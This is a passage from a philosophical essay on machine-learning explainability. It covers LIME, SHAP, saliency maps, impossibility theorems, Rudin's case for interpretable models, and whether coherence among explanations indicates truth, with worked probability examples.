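Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Krishnan thinks they should pursue those aims directly, by whatever method works. For the woman, a fresh reading of her mammogram might be more useful than an explanation. Someone who suspects a lender of discrimination could compare its decisions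 on similar applicants of different ethnic origins without examining the lender's network.

Krishnan also doubts that the mechanism would give people what they want, since a causal path through a network does not justify its output. Krishnan compares citing such a path to answering the question "why?" by describing the firing of one's neurons (quoted in Pedeferri, 2021, *Against Interpretability*). This is a good point about requests for a justification, but the woman the lender refused because of her ethnic origin needed to know the actual cause. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

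Statistics about a group can show that a lender discriminates without showing that it discriminated against a particular applicant. They also cannot identify the factors in her own case, which the law sometimes entitles her to know. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* accepts that people already tend to judge machine learning by its reliability, but argues that this is insufficient where using a model needs a moral justification. If ethnic origin helped predict who repays, a lender that used it would be more accurate but would still wrong the applicant.

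### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often want to know why something happens as well as what will happen. In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that an opaque model can help with this too, writing that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena" (quoted in Beisbart, *Digging deeper with deep learning?*). She thinks the main obstacle to understanding is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

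Durán's face classifier has an extreme form of this problem. Someone could read every weight and still have no evidence that the shape of a face has anything to do with crime. The problem is much less severe for a mammography model, because radiologists already know a good deal about how tumours appear in an image, whether or not they know how the model detects them.

Beisbart is less optimistic and uses weather forecasting as an example. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues used almost no knowledge of meteorology to train networks that predicted four variables, including air temperature near the ground, across the whole globe. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather centre, and later networks have beaten traditional forecasting models. But a scientist who learns from such a network that a storm is coming does not thereby understand why. According to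 Beisbart, the network would have to contain an explanation, and the scientist would need grounds for accepting it and the ability to draw conclusions from it. Scientists usually don't know whether a network contains any explanation at all, so opacity hinders understanding even if the forecasts are excellent.

Beisbart accepts that scientists can still use a network as one tool in a longer investigation, so the disagreement with Sullivan is mostly about how much the network contributes by itself. For example, a meteorologist could rerun the forecast with cooler air near the ground and see whether the predicted storm disappears. This would show whether the network's forecast depends on the temperature of that air. The meteorologist would still need evidence from physics or from other storms to conclude that the real storm depended on it too.

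## Explanations computed after the fact

A meteorologist who reruns a network's forecast with cooler air is explaining its output by hand. Post hoc methods automate similar work. They change an input many times, or calculate how the output would respond to small changes, then summarise the results as a list of words, a set of scores, a coloured picture or a sentence about what would have changed the output. Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, but without any such procedure.

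### A simple copy of the model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain how a program classified an email, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the program on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight for each word, and counts the copies that most resemble the original more heavily. For a photograph, it greys out patches instead of deleting words. Formally, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

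$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ is the extra weight for copies close to the input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the weighted copies, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by allowing no more than ten words.

A LIME explanation is a claim about how the model behaves near one input, not about the steps inside the model or its behavior on distant inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that it can fail even locally. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. A weighted sum also cannot describe a model whose response near the input is too irregular, so they suggest measuring how well the sum fits and telling users the result.

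LIME can still reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and got 94 per cent of its test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57 per cent. A version trained without many of these words scored 89 per cent on the posts and 69 per cent on the web pages. Choosing between the two by their scores on the posts would therefore have favoured the one that did worse on the web pages. The web page test also exposed the fault, but LIME showed which words to remove.

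In a smaller experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the photographs a second time may explain a little of the change, but probably not much.

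### Two answers from one formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides an output among the features of the input. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with no information about the input, so that the best guess is the model's average output, and then revealing the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it appears. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

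$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the credit for feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division of its kind that meets three requirements. The credits must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its credit must not fall.

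The theorem does not specify $v(S)$, though. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide how to fill them in. A small example shows how much depends on that decision. A model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

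| Features known | Expected output, gaps filled from the data's correlations | Expected output, gaps filled independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the row for $x_2$. Someone who uses the correlations will infer from $x_2 = 1$ that $x_1$ is also 1. Someone who fills the gap independently will give $x_1$ its average value whatever $x_2$ is. There are two possible orders, each with weight one half, so the correlations give

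$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

and independent filling gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

Both answers follow the formula. The equal split fits the data, in which either feature is enough to predict the output, but it credits a feature the model never uses. Suppose $x_1$ records which of two districts an applicant lives in and $x_2$ records her ethnic origin. A model that used only the district would get scores of 0.25 and 0.25, and so would a model that used only ethnic origin, so the woman who suspects discrimination could not tell from the scores which model the lender used.

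Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the correlations between features, but several of their practical methods assume the features are independent to simplify the calculation. In this example, that assumption describes the model better than the definition does. A correlation, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of the two things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also stress this limit for research on the insides of language models. To find out which feature the model uses, someone has to run it on an input where the two features differ.

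Inputs such as (0, 1) never occur in the data, and a network may respond to impossible combinations in ways that have little to do with its behaviour in use. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard methods can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the group as a whole. In the example, the pair would get 0.5 however one filled the gaps. That score is correct, but it doesn't help the woman who needs to know which of the two features the lender used.

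### Maps of pixels and changes that would reverse a decision

A saliency map colours the pixels of a photograph by their importance to a label. The simplest version uses the gradient, $\partial S / \partial x$, the rate at which the label's score $S$ would change if the pixel $x$ changed slightly. Another version multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness to estimate how much the pixel contributed. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. The heatmap that revealed the copyright tag came from a related method that, in some simple networks, gives the same result as multiplying gradient by brightness.

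A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant in the points system would have been accepted with four more years at her address, €6,000 more in monthly income, or €1,000 more in monthly income and no missed payment. Each of these explanations is true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But the lender can choose which one to give her, and hearing only about the €6,000 would be discouraging. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that different counterfactuals for the same decision can contradict each other, and that people can manipulate some of the procedures that search for them.

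### Pictures that outlast the network

Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers randomized the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and redrew the maps after each stage.

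In another test, they shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained smaller networks on them. These networks got more than 95 per cent of their training examples right by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of pixels counting for and against the label disappeared almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still easy to see after several stages of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps.

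A map can also respond to the network and still explain very little. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which the map of the evidence that a dog is a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence.

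Later researchers have repeated the randomisation checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to its own maps, found that they changed a good deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would also pass. The check is a minimum requirement for methods used to find faults in a network, and failing it is a good reason to reject one.

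### Misleading on purpose and by accident

An organisation may want its model's explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated by race or gender on real records but not on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. The two kinds of record are not hard to tell apart, because the artificial ones combine values in ways that real ones don't. The resulting explanations hid the discrimination. Because these models were built to deceive, they don't show how often an ordinary model's explanation misleads. But the result matters a great deal if a lender offers a SHAP chart as proof that it treats people fairly.

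Even without sabotage, different methods often explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

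How much the methods disagreed depended on the data and on which methods were compared. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86 per cent of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding.

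Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. In the points system, the missed payment ranks first by gradient, because one missed payment changes the score by 10 points, more than a year at an address or €1,000 of income does. The applicant's four years at her address rank first by contribution, because they added 12 points and the missed payment subtracted 10. Both rankings are correct. Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between these two methods, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, on the criminal records. A person who reads both results as lists of "the most important features" will think they contradict each other, when they may not.

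This excuse doesn't cover every case, and it doesn't help someone who has to act on one of the lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more about them. That would reduce some confusion, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

### Guessing which way the output will move

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at the answer. The theorem covers any method that is *complete*, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

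The problem appears even with a single feature. Suppose a model's output is the applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.5. An applicant with an income of 0.5 gets the average output, so her income gets a score of zero, even though any rise in income would raise the output. Now suppose the output rises with income up to a peak and then falls. An applicant just past the peak still gets an output well above average, so her income gets a positive score, even though earning more would lower the output. Both scores correctly measure distance from the average, but it is a mistake to treat them as predictions of how the output would change if her income rose.

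To state the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine someone using the scores to decide between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature increases the output or that it decreases it. Sensitivity and specificity mean what they did in the screening trial, with the behaviour in place of the cancer, except that Bilodeau and colleagues take each for the least favourable model. For any rule based only on the scores,

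$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it does as well as the best such rule. The proof works by changing the model far away from the applicant. This shifts the average, and therefore the score, but leaves the model's behaviour near her unchanged.

The theorem applies to models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes most neural networks but not a plain weighted sum, where these methods work. It also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could show which way to move a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case.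 LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and people rarely ask about one pixel.

Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. For ten features of a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the cases in which the output is sensitive, with no false alarms. This is practical for a loan application, but nobody could do it for every combination of pixels in a photograph, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

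Researchers have since debated what should replace or constrain these methods. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require a method to give consistent results when someone varies how they apply it before its agreement with other methods can count as evidence. The position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, goes further and recommends that experts certify models by checking their outputs, as reliabilists would, and stop trying to explain opaque models to users afterwards, though it still considers the methods useful for finding faults. Part of its case is true by definition, because its glossary counts a model as opaque only if any explanation of it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But people can often test an explanation whose faithfulness is unknown, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut out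 the copyright tag.

### Readable models from the start

Rudin argues against using opaque models for serious decisions partly because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. A completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell which cases these are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

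This argument works best against explanations that are themselves models, such as LIME's weighted sum. The statement "Without the missed payment, you would still have been refused" is completely true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the lender's model. A bank can also find out whether an explanation fails for a particular applicant by comparing its output with the model's.

It is harder to tell whether the two agree for the same reasons. Rudin describes a real case similar to Zerilli's reoffending tool. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS, like Zerilli's tool, may not use race directly.

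Rudin proposes instead using models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Rudin disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least for data that already come as meaningful entries in a table. Three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype one entry in a hundred, $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 per cent, of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent, and readable results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

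COMPAS is a slightly awkward example because it is closed to inspection partly as a trade secret, and a secret formula may be simple. But the comparison does show that courts could have had a readable tool that was just as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule, which would forbid opaque models in decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless whoever deploys the model can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. That would be very hard to prove, since it means showing that nobody could build one. Requiring deployers to make a serious attempt at building a readable model and to publish the results would achieve much of the same purpose.

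### When a simplification is good enough

Critics say that LIME offers only a rationalisation, because it computes something different from the network it explains and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post hoc methods such as LIME by comparing them, much as Páez does, to the idealised models that scientists use. Fleisher also points out that many developers consider deep networks much more accurate for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where a readable substitute may not be available.

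Sullivan accepts that being false does not by itself make an assumption objectionable, but asks which false assumptions do harm. The ideal gas law assumes that particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the assumption leaves out only a detail that makes little difference. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use other equations. In 2021, by contrast, a Dutch government institute simplified a model of nitrogen pollution by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

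Sullivan applies a theory on which a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result, and finds that leading methods for scoring features and generating counterfactuals often fail this test. Whether a simplification is good also depends on its purpose. In the two-input example, the equal split is a fair summary for someone who wants to predict the model's output and may see only one of the inputs, because either input is enough. But it distorts whether the lender's model uses ethnic origin, so it is a poor summary for someone who wants to know that.

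Fleisher's defence therefore suits an engineer looking for faults. LIME's weighted sum only approximated the newsgroup classifier, but this did no harm because the researchers used the sum to find suspicious words and then tested the classifier on other data. The defence also suits image models, as long as someone checks the map by editing the photograph.

Rudin's advice is better for decisions about people that are based on a form, such as loans and parole. A readable model will often be just as accurate there, and the reasons an applicant receives are the ones that produced her score. If a lender insists on a network, it can at least give her counterfactuals it has checked by running the network on her application.

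A regulator investigating that lender can't rely on LIME or SHAP. A lender that built a model to deceive its inspectors won't tell them where the explanation goes wrong, whereas physicists know what the gas law leaves out and roughly when it will fail. The regulator needs to examine the model itself, or test it with realistic applications that the lender can't recognise as tests.

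## Does coherence show that an explanation is true?

Suppose a regulator tests the lender's model with realistic applications, and the lender's explanation of the model fits every result. Jacovi and colleagues would call the explanation successful after a long enough search for contradictions. Defenders of mechanisms would ask why that is a reason to think the explanation is true.

### Odds that do not move

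Take again the classifier for which every horse photograph has a copyright tag and no other photograph does. One person thinks that it responds to the horse's shape, another that it responds to the tag. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two accounts after some test results. They are the odds before the tests, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two accounts gave to those results:

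$$\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{results})}{P(\text{tag}\mid\text{results})}=\frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{tag})}\times\frac{P(\text{results}\mid\text{shape})}{P(\text{results}\mid\text{tag})}$$

The shape account and the tag account give each result on ordinary photographs the same probability, so these results don't change the odds between them. Someone who starts out thinking the shape account four times as likely as the tag account will still think so after ten thousand such photographs. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The tests do count against accounts that predicted different results, such as the account that the classifier responds to grass.

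Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, however often these checks are repeated, but a magnet shows it at once.

For the classifier, a photograph of a car with the tag pasted on can serve the same purpose as the magnet. Suppose the classifier labels the car a horse, and this result had a probability of 0.95 if the tag account is true and 0.05 if the shape account is true. The odds in favour of the shape account then fall from 4 to $4 \times 0.05/0.95 = 0.21$. If these are the only two candidates, the tag account is now 83 per cent likely.

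They aren't the only two, though. The classifier might accept either cue, or require both:

| Account | Horse without a tag | Car with a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | "horse" | not "horse" |
| Tag only | not "horse" | "horse" |
| Either is enough | "horse" | "horse" |
| Both are needed | not "horse" | not "horse" |

Two well-chosen photographs distinguish all four accounts, provided the classifier follows one of them exactly. But someone has to think of the tag first.

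### What three hundred tests establish

The formula for a wrong account's chance of passing $n$ random tests also works backwards. If an account has passed $n$ tests without a contradiction, the highest contradiction rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 tests and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

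Medical researchers use this bound when no patient in a study has suffered a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and all seven keep their hearing, researchers can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 per cent. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small study came to harm.

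The bound applies only to inputs drawn independently from the same source as the tests. If all 300 test photographs show horses with tags, the shape account and the tag account both get a bound of 1 per cent. But if the classifier relies only on the tag and is then used on photographs like those in the real collection, where about a fifth of the horses had a tag, the shape account will be wrong about four in five of the horse photographs.

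A bound for the whole collection also does not necessarily hold for every part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drugs, notes that researchers can apply the rule separately to groups of patients, such as those of one age or sex. If only 20 of the 300 photographs were taken at night, the bound for night photographs is about 14 per cent.

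Jacovi and colleagues face a further difficulty because they let a listener adjust an account after each contradiction and carry on. The tests that prompted the adjustment can't count in favour of the new account, since the listener designed it to fit them. The count of supporting tests should therefore restart at zero after each adjustment. If someone patches an account nine times in 300 tests, most recently at test 280, only the last 20 tests can count in favour of the current version.

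Even a contradiction rate of exactly zero is compatible with a false account, such as the Clock account of a Pizza network.

### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether agreement among beliefs is a sign that they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence by itself, but false witnesses could have told so many different stories that it would be a remarkable coincidence if several told the same one.

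A simpler case, with yes-or-no reports, shows how much depends on the word "independently". Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and each of two witnesses is 80 per cent reliable. That means a witness affirms the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one witness affirms it, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.31$$

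If the second witness affirms it independently, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2} = 0.64$$

If the second witness copies the first, the probability stays at 0.31. If the second witness tosses a coin to decide whether to copy or to report independently, it rises only to 0.40. In all three cases a listener hears the same two reports, and they cohere perfectly.

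Lewis held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. In 1985 Laurence BonJour replied that Lewis's own example showed "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are independent. On the usual definitions, BonJour was wrong. A witness has no credibility if their report is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Such a report multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, so the odds stay the same however many independent witnesses agree. Michael Huemer published the first proof of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general one in 2002.

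Huemer later changed his mind and defends coherence in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* He now counts a report as lacking credibility of its own if it gives no support when the other witness fails to confirm it. On that definition, agreement between two such witnesses can raise the probability of what they report. But then one witness's report must also raise that probability slightly, since the other witness may agree. This slight support seems close to the initial credibility Lewis asked for.

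### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

Philosophers call a measure of coherence *truth-conducive* if, when witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, a set of reports that the measure rates as more coherent is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. They consider only measures calculated from the probabilities of the reported statements and of their combinations.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first theorem against such measures in 2003 and presented it again in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006). They compare two sets of three statements. Each set has a 5 per cent prior probability of being entirely true, but the rest of the probability is spread differently. In the first set, there is a 55 per cent chance that all three statements are false. In the second, there is a 70 per cent chance that exactly two are false. Three independent,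 equally reliable sources then report the three statements. Reliability runs from 0 for a source no better than chance to 1 for a source that never affirms a falsehood.

With a reliability of 0.5, the first set is more likely to be true (17 per cent against 15), but with a reliability of 0.9, the second is (65 per cent against 61). Coherence is supposed to depend only on the statements, so a measure of it must rank the two sets in the same order in both cases. Whichever set it ranks higher will therefore be the less likely one in one of the two cases.

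Olsson objects that a measure could avoid the problem by giving both sets the same score. This works only if the rule doesn't apply to ties. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 2003 definition requires a set that is at least as coherent as another to be at least as likely to be true. Two sets with equal scores would therefore have to be equally probable, and these two are not. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

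Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a different theorem about the simplest possible case, in which two witnesses tell exactly the same story. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability $r$, or guessing. The story has a prior probability of $h$, and a guessing witness tells it with that same probability whether or not it is true. After both have told it, its probability is

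$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

Putting some values into Olsson's formula shows the trouble:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Story with prior 0.1 | Story with prior 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Two witnesses who were guessing would rarely both tell the unlikely story. If there is a fair chance that they are reliable, their agreement is therefore good evidence that they are, and the unlikely story ends up more probable than the other. If they are probably guessing, its low initial probability matters more, and it remains less probable. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence divides the probability that both reports are true by the product of their separate probabilities. The unlikely story scores 10 and the other 2.5, which is the wrong order in the bottom row.

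Olsson proved that no measure can be both truth-conducive and informative in this situation. A measure is informative if it gives some pairs of identical reports higher scores than others. A measure that gives every such pair a score of 1 is truth-conducive, but it can't help anyone decide which story to believe.

Agreement can still be evidence under both theorems, since it doubled the probability in the example of the two independent witnesses. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set is usually more probable. Other philosophers dispute which things should be held equal. Adding conditions helps, but according to the encyclopedia, adding enough of them makes the rule true by definition.

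I don't think the theorems directly undermine Jacovi and colleagues' standard. The theorems concern doubtful reports, but anyone can read the label a classifier gives a test photograph. The standard's problem is underdetermination, which would remain even if every observation were certain. The theorems matter more when someone combines several explanations, none known to be faithful, and is impressed that they fit together.

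A more complete narrative can be more coherent without being more likely to be true. People told that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly may suspect a mistake. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the story coherent, but the three statements together can't be more probable than the first two unless there is further evidence, such as a credible report that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, debris on the camera would explain why a car misread a speed sign, but that is one more claim that could be false, so someone should check the camera.

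### When explanation methods agree

Schuster and Boge treat agreement between explanation methods much as Lewis treated agreement between witnesses. They quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Nobody has a list of correct explanations to check LIME, SHAP or a saliency map against. But if methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

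They add the condition that explanations of different models, or of clearly different outputs, should usually differ. Guided backpropagation produces pictures that hardly depend on what a network has learned. Like the witness with no credibility, it adds almost no support when it agrees with another method.

Schuster and Boge suggest that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are, at first sight, prone to different errors. This is doubtful for LIME and SHAP, because both often run the model on artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues exploited this to fool both methods. If a lender did the same, the agreement between LIME and SHAP would be no better evidence than the copied report. Likewise, the strong correlation that Krishna and colleagues found between the two methods' rankings of image patches may mean that both were right, or only that both work by hiding patches. Schuster and Boge cite other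 studies in which the two rarely agree, so the correlation can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

Agreement between methods is also stronger evidence when there were more wrong answers to choose from. Two methods that each pick the most important of three features at random will agree a third of the time. With eleven words to choose from, they will agree one time in eleven. Agreement on a small tag in the corner of a large photograph is therefore stronger evidence than agreement that income matters to a loan decision.

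Researchers could test whether two methods make errors independently by trying both on models whose workings they already know. If each method is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 4 per cent. But if both are wrong in 18 per cent, the second method adds little independent evidence. Schuster and Boge's paper is conceptual and reports no such experiment. They leave it to later studies to measure how strongly meeting their criteria correlates with being correct, and they accept that "consistency alone does not ensure correctness".

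### A budget that includes interventions

Defenders of coherence have a good reply to much of this: listeners don't have to test an account on random inputs. They can pick contrast cases, such as the horse without a tag and the car with one. Also testing rare and awkward inputs will expose many false accounts that 300 ordinary photographs would miss. If an account passes all these tests, the evidence for it is stronger than the 3/n bound alone, because the listeners chose cases in which rival accounts would have failed.

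This reply narrows the gap, but I don't think it makes coherence a test of mechanism. Changing the input can show that the output depends on the tag, but not which parts of the network detect it. A tester could also delete a particular group of neurons, but "it relies on the tag" implies nothing about what should happen then, so no result could contradict it. Changing a network's internal states can test an account only if the account already includes claims about the network's parts. Those who want a mechanism therefore have to ask for such claims in addition to coherence. Thagard, the most prominent defender of explanatory coherence, comes close to agreeing. According to the encyclopedia, he connects coherence with approximate truth when explaining means describing causal mechanisms.

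Underdetermination is also a problem for mechanistic explanations. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing a component changes the output, the component influences the output on the prompts tested, but there may be other routes to that output. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

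In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

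The researchers searched for every part of the network that gives all the right answers by itself, and found 85. On average, each could be read as a series of logical steps in 536 ways. They also started from two candidate methods and looked for places in the network that might carry out their intermediate steps. To test a place, they replaced its activation with one that stood for a different intermediate value and checked whether the output changed as the method implied. For both methods, they found ways to match steps to places that passed every test, 159 in total.

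The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. A network with six hidden neurons can't contain 85 separate circuits, so many of them must overlap heavily, and Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same method in different neurons. But two different methods that both pass every intervention are hard to dismiss. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though not to one. Nobody can run the full search on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be different there, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

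They also ask whether a single correct explanation is necessary. Physicists have no trouble using both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. Joshi and colleagues are more concerned about having several explanations, because those that work equally well in the laboratory can fail elsewhere. For example, researchers have edited facts in language models, but the edits stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

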